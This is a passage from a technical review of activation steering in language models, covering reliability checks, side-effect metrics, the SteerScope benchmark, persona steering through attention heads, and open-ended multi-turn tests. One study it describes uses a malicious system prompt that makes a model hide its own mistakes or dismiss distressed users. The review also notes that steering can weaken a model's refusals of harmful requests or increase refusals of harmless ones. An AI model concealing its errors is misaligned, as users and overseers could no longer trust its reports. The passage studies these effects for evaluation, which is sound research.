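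Tests in which a program checks every answer are more informative, and the newer methods still fail often in them. With the larger Gemma, PSR alone failed on more than a quarter of the formatting instructions, and the DIAL adapter failed on nearly half of the prompts in a similar test. Prompting failed less often in both. These failure rates don't show whether steering made any particular answer worse. The newer methods clearly have better averages, but their users should still test them on individual inputs.

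### A reliability checklist

1. Measure the effect on each input. Run every test input with and without steering and record the change, using log-odds for fixed answers or a judge's score for free text. For pictures, use the same starting noise and compare CLIP similarity. When the program samples text at random, generate several answers per input, since a single pair can differ by chance. Report the share of inputs that moved backwards and the size of the worst effects next to the average.

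2. Test on held-out prompts that resemble real use. Include other system prompts, different formats and users who ask for the opposite. Run the unsteered model under each condition too. The number of inputs matters: if none of 100 moves backwards, the true share could still be about 3%.

3. Repeat the fitting on different samples of the data. Compute the vector from several random halves of the examples, and compare the effects on the same test inputs as well as the cosine similarity between vectors. If different inputs fail each time, removing the known failures from the application won't make it safe.

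4. Add random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and strength. Li and colleagues and Xu both did this and found that random directions barely changed the average score. On balanced two-choice questions, a random vector should move about half of the inputs each way, so a real vector with a backward share near 50% is doing no better.

5. Put the best prompt through the same tests. Prompts also fail on some inputs, and a steering method with a lower average may still be preferable if it fails less often.

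6. Repeat the whole procedure after changing the model. Decide beforehand what share of failures is acceptable. A cheerful tone that is missing from one answer in ten may not matter, but a safety measure that works backwards that often is unusable.

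## Measuring side effects and output quality

An intervention can have its intended effect on every input and still damage the rest of the output, or make the model worse at unrelated tasks. Common tests can miss these side effects, because repetitive text often gets good perplexity scores and exam scores can stay the same while the model's writing gets much worse. In broader tests, stronger steering generally does more damage, and it is hard to do better than a good prompt when side effects are counted.

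### What over-steering looks like

In text, the most obvious sign of degraded output is repetition, as in SmolLM3's loop about being a carrot. A less obvious sign is that answers to different requests become alike. In Macocco and colleagues' tests, the average similarity between a method's answers predicted very well how strongly they showed the concept. Some similarity is unavoidable, since a thousand texts about carrots will resemble each other, but the loops increased it.

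Over-steering an image generator removes things requested in the prompt, such as the microscope that disappeared when HyperTransport steered towards a "cosmic aesthetic". The image may still look good, so a score for image quality alone won't detect the loss. Input Fidelity can, because it compares the image with the original prompt.

### Why perplexity misses repetition

Many steering papers use perplexity to check that text is still fluent. A language model reads the text and computes

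perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Lower values mean that the text was easier to predict, which many papers treat as a sign of fluency.

A loop is very easy to predict. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and the first five each have a probability of 0.05. The other 15 only repeat them, so the model gives each a probability of 0.95. The perplexity is then about 2.2, far better than an ordinary sentence's. The table shows four of Macocco and colleagues' examples, with perplexity measured by a separate model, OLMo2-13B. The last column is the number of different words divided by the total.

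| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.54 | 58% |
| A story opening about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 | 0.22 | 90% |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.70 | 86% |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity, and the well-formed question has the highest because "carrot" is unexpected there and a short text has few other tokens to offset it. Fine-tuned models also had high perplexity because they wrote in a more original style, which is harmless. For example, one described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

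Across all combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with the judge model's fluency scores, while the type–token ratio (the share of distinct words) had a correlation of 0.81. Measures that take little compute also worked well for the concept itself. The similarity between the text and the concept word, computed with a small embedding model, had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept score. For toxicity, the share of answers that a small classifier labeled harmless had a correlation of 0.96 with the judge's score.

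These correlations use 48 averages, one for each combination, so they support using the low-compute measures to compare methods, but not to grade a single answer. The concept measure also needs a fluency check alongside it because it gives high scores to loops. In the table, the repeated phrase gets a higher similarity score than the informative passage. The type–token ratio falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so it is a fair comparison only between texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues also warn that it may not be sensitive enough for better steering methods, whose damage could be subtler than a loop.

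The judge's scores are also imperfect. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with the judge was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and only 0.46 for following the instruction. The judge often scored instruction-following too high, for example when a model told to "explain a belief" merely defined the word.

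Some papers instead use perplexity to measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary text written by people. This avoids the problem with loops, but it doesn't measure the quality of what the steered model writes.

### SteerScope: plotting the effect against the damage

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SteerScope, which tests 23 methods with 15 metrics on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods include LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. SteerScope uses AxBench's 500 concepts, and GPT-4o-mini is again the judge.

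One of the metrics is AxBench's concept score, which measures the intended effect. Eleven others measure side effects:

- relevance to the request and fluency, both scored by the judge
- knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics and following checkable instructions
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

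The last three metrics cover other languages and dependence on the training data.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues compare each score with the unsteered model's, divide the loss by the range of the scale and average the results:

side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

For measures where a lower score is better, they reverse the sign. A fall in exam accuracy from 70% to 60% counts as 0.10, and so does a fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8. They repeat this at each strength and plot a curve of side effects against concept score for every adjustable method. A method that does well at one strength may do poorly over the whole curve.

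On both models, no steering method got a higher concept score than the main prompting baseline without also causing more side effects. In this baseline, a language model writes a short prompt for each concept. The most competitive steering method was A-PSR, Prompt Steering Replacement applied at every layer. At the steering strength that gave its best AxBench score, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

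This shows what an AxBench score leaves out. It does not show that prompting is better than A-PSR, because A-PSR had a stronger effect as well as more side effects. The next table gives results from a separate test of 50 concepts on the 9-billion-parameter model, all relative to no steering. The first three columns use scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in AxBench score |
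|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

A-PSR has the highest AxBench score, which agrees with Heyman and Vandeputte's own results. Its relevance falls by 10% of the scale and its fluency by 5%. If the losses were similar in the main test, an average side effect of 0.12 would mean that the other nine measures, none of which AxBench includes, fell by about 13% of their range on average.

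The fixed prompt contains an instruction to include the concept "even if it is not related to the question". It produced slightly more of the concept than A-PSR did but reduced relevance far more. Users can therefore also trade relevance for more of the concept by rewording a prompt, though less precisely than with a strength setting.

Methods that compute a direction without training generally had a worse trade-off between concept expression and relevance than trained methods. With difference in means, for example, relevance fell almost as much as concept expression rose.

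On the smaller model, light steering with some methods raised accuracy on the MMLU exam, which the steering did not target. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance could produce the gain, it should appear in both directions, so it probably comes from overlap between the concept and the ability being tested. With another concept, such overlap could just as easily lower accuracy.

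### Other languages and small training sets

SteerScope also tests whether the effect persists when the request is in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. Retention is the average gain in AxBench score in those languages divided by the gain in English, so 1 means the gains are equal. In the middle columns, the first number is for English and the second is for the other languages.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
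|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

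Steering usually still adds the concept in languages other than English, but it damages the output more. HyperSteer adds as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but its relevance loss doubles and its fluency loss almost triples. A team that tested only whether the concept appeared would miss this damage. FLAS on the smaller model is an exception because it loses more than half of its effect on the concept.

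The gap between steering and prompting is much smaller on the 9-billion-parameter model. Three steering methods had higher retention than the prompt, but two of them, a linear probe and a method that uses principal components, had gained very little in English. The probe's retention of 1.23 reflects an increase from 0.21 to 0.26. The third, A-PSR, is the only strong method of the three, and its retention is barely higher than the prompt's.

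To measure sample efficiency, Yang and colleagues trained the methods on 6 to 144 examples per concept and calculated how much of the full gain each kept. HyperSteer and difference in means kept a relatively large share with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more to approach their best results.

When choosing a method, the size of the gain matters more than the share kept. With 24 examples on the larger model, A-PSR gained 0.91 in AxBench score, compared with 0.71 for HyperSteer, 0.21 for difference in means, 0.17 for FLAS and 0.09 for LoRA. The prompt gained 1.06 with no examples. HyperSteer is efficient partly because it learns from all the concepts together, so a few examples of each add up.

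The choice of examples matters too. On the smaller model, Yang and colleagues trained each method on five different sets of 24 examples. The gain from difference in means averaged 0.027, less than its typical standard deviation of 0.039 between sets. A-PSR averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

### How far the SteerScope results apply

Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer or larger ones. The single-layer methods steered layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored clearly better at layer 10 of the smaller model than at layer 20. Using layer 20 therefore probably disadvantaged the single-layer methods on the smaller model, but not A-PSR, which steers every layer.

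Two of the methods also differ from their original versions. FLAS trained on 500 concepts instead of about 16,000, and its answers were limited to half the length allowed in its own paper. These differences may explain why it scores below the prompt here, when it matched or beat the prompt in that paper. The HyperSteer network had 4 layers instead of 22 or more. The scores are a fair guide to how the methods perform with modest training, but not to their best performance.

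Yang and colleagues used one strength per method for all concepts in their tests of languages and training data. They chose each strength on the same English prompts they used for scoring, which slightly favours methods with a strength setting. AxBench chose a separate strength for each method and concept, which helps steering more.

The combined side-effect score weights all metrics equally, but someone building a poetry tool may not care about mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested whether the weighting matters by drawing a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method beat the prompt in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, these shares dropped to 89% and 92%. The main result therefore doesn't depend on equal weights, although a user who cares about only one or two side effects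 might find a steering method that beats the prompt on those.

Averaging can also hide opposite changes, and reweighting doesn't solve this. If a vector makes the model refuse more requests of every kind, the safety score improves and the score for harmless requests gets worse, so the two partly cancel. On the larger model, the ranking of methods by refusals of harmless requests had little in common with their rankings on most other measures, and sometimes ran the opposite way. It helps to look at the separate scores before the average.

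### When coherence breaks, and where to steer instead

Amplifying a trait tends to make a model's writing incoherent at lower steering strengths than suppressing it does. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, March 2026) tested six personas, including evil, humorous and sycophantic, on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored both the trait and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. With difference-in-means vectors in the residual stream, coherence fell in both directions as the strength increased, but it fell earlier and more steeply when the vector amplified the trait, for every persona on both models.

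Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the text moves from what the model normally writes. Suppressing an evil persona returns the model towards its usual helpful style, whereas amplifying one makes it write text it rarely produces. A strength that is safe for removing a trait may therefore be too high for adding it.

The standard tests mostly missed the collapse in coherence. For all personas except hallucination, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity on Qwen rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although amplifying did much more damage. Accuracy at following checkable instructions fell, but only at strengths higher than those where coherence first declined. MMLU probably missed the problem because the vector acted only on the model's answer, which in MMLU is a single token. The model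 read each question unsteered, and its answer was too short to ramble.

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene, because it mixes the outputs of all earlier layers and steering there also amplifies unrelated information. They looked for the place where the persona enters the stream:

1. Compute difference-in-means vectors at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward step.
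2. Find the attention layer after which the persona's direction in the residual stream changes sharply and then stays the same.
3. Score each attention head in that layer by the dot product of its own contribution with the vector for the whole attention output.
4. Steer only the heads with the highest scores.

In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. To check that they matter, Izawa and colleagues set the output of high-scoring heads to zero in Qwen while prompting it for a persona. The persona became much weaker, while coherence and MMLU accuracy barely changed.

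They then compared the average trait scores that steering at each of five places could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Across six personas, each amplified and suppressed, steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For amplifying humour in Qwen, the score was 60.7 with the three heads, 29.6 in the residual stream just after the attention step, and 17.8 in the residual stream at the end of the layer, the usual place to steer.

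The exceptions on Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better. Amplifying these harmful traits through the heads also sometimes lowered exam scores more than doing so through the residual stream. Choosing the heads therefore helps most with style and suppression. It may also be harder in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, but they were spread over several layers.

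### Open-ended answers and long conversations

Most tests of steering use a single short exchange. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) tests steering in longer exchanges on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A malicious system prompt instructs the model to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive of upset users, and the test is whether steering can restore honesty or compassion.

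The paper compares uniform steering with two methods that leave most tokens alone. Both measure how far an activation lies along the steering direction v, which has length 1, and act only if ρ = h · v is below a boundary m. A classifier trained to separate the good answers from the bad ones supplies the boundary. The first method moves the activation to a fixed target s:

h → h + (s − ρ)v

The second moves it by an amount that depends on how far below the boundary it lies:

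h → h + 2α(m − ρ)v

At α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary. If m is 2 and s is 6, the target method moves an activation at 1 to 6, while the mirror method moves it to 3. Both methods leave an activation at 3 unchanged.

The table shows results for Llama at each method's chosen setting. Trait and coherence scores range from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model's MMLU accuracy was 82.2%.

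| Condition | Honesty / coherence | MMLU, honesty vector | Compassion / coherence | MMLU, compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | n/a | 81 / 94 | n/a |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | n/a | 25 / 88 | n/a |
| Uniform steering | 75 / 89 | About 69 | 78 / 87 | About 75 |
| Target method | 77 / 87 | 65.8 | 75 / 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 / 89 | 78.9 | 71 / 95 | 82.1 |

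All three methods undo much of the malicious prompt's effect, though none makes the model as honest as one with a good prompt. Uniform steering lowers MMLU scores by about 13 points when used for honesty and 7 when used for compassion. The mirror method lowers them by at most about 3 points but restores less of each trait.

The target method did worst on MMLU with the honesty vector, losing 16 points. In Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions often fell below the honesty boundary, so the method steered text that needed no correction. It did not have this problem in Qwen. Counting how often a selective method acts on neutral text can reveal this problem before deployment.

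MMLU scores changed a lot here but hardly at all in Izawa and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including those in the question, so the vector also affected how the model processed the question. Steering only the answer harmed coherence slightly less but was much less effective against the malicious prompt. Under uniform steering, the honesty score was 75 with every token steered and 38 with only the answer steered.

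In the multi-turn tests, a second copy of the model played the user. The tests included 20 five-turn conversations about concealed mistakes and 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. Herbster and colleagues counted how often the steered model reused sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns. They compared each method with the unsteered model because unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation gets longer.

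All three methods kept the restored trait throughout the conversation, but uniform steering produced the most repetition and the mirror method the least. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering, and coherence declined over the ten turns. A single-turn test would have missed most of this deterioration. The repetition probably builds up because the model rereads its own steered answers, which makes a phrase repeated in one turn more likely in the next.

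### A minimum evaluation

Earlier studies cited by Yang and colleagues found that steering a model towards one behaviour can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, so safety needs retesting after any intervention, even one unrelated to safety.

A steering method should pass at least the checks below before anyone relies on it. Someone with little time can start with the first three, which are quick to run and will rule out many candidates.

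| Check | How to do it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Whole curve | Test strengths from zero until the output clearly breaks, and plot the effect against each side effect | A good setting right next to a collapse |
| Prompting baseline | Put the best available prompt through the same tests | Damage that a prompt would have avoided |
| Fluency | Use a judge's score and the share of distinct words, and read a sample of the answers | Loops that perplexity rewards |
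| Relevance | Score the answer against the request, or use Input Fidelity for pictures | Lost content |
| Capability | Combine an exam with tasks that need long answers, and steer the same tokens as in real use | Damage to unrelated skills |
| Safety | Measure compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones separately | Weaker refusals, or too many |
| Real conditions | Include long conversations and every language that users will write in | Damage that builds up or appears only outside English |

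Methods should be compared at settings where they have the same effect. If one method reaches a concept score of 1.2 with a side effect of 0.05 and another reaches the same score with a side effect of 0.12, the first is better. This comparison also shows when a method has no setting that is both strong enough and safe enough.

Safety scores should be reported with a fluency score, because a judge will probably count an incoherent answer to a harmful request as safe. Judge models should also be checked against human ratings. In AxBench, five people rated a sample of steered answers, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58. The raters agreed with each other no better (0.57), so small differences between methods on these scores mean little.

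Running every test on every concept soon takes a lot of time. SteerScope ran the fast tests on all 500 concepts and the slow ones, such as mathematics and harmful requests, on a fixed sample of 50. A team with many concepts can do the same if it uses the same sample for every method and includes the concepts that matter most.
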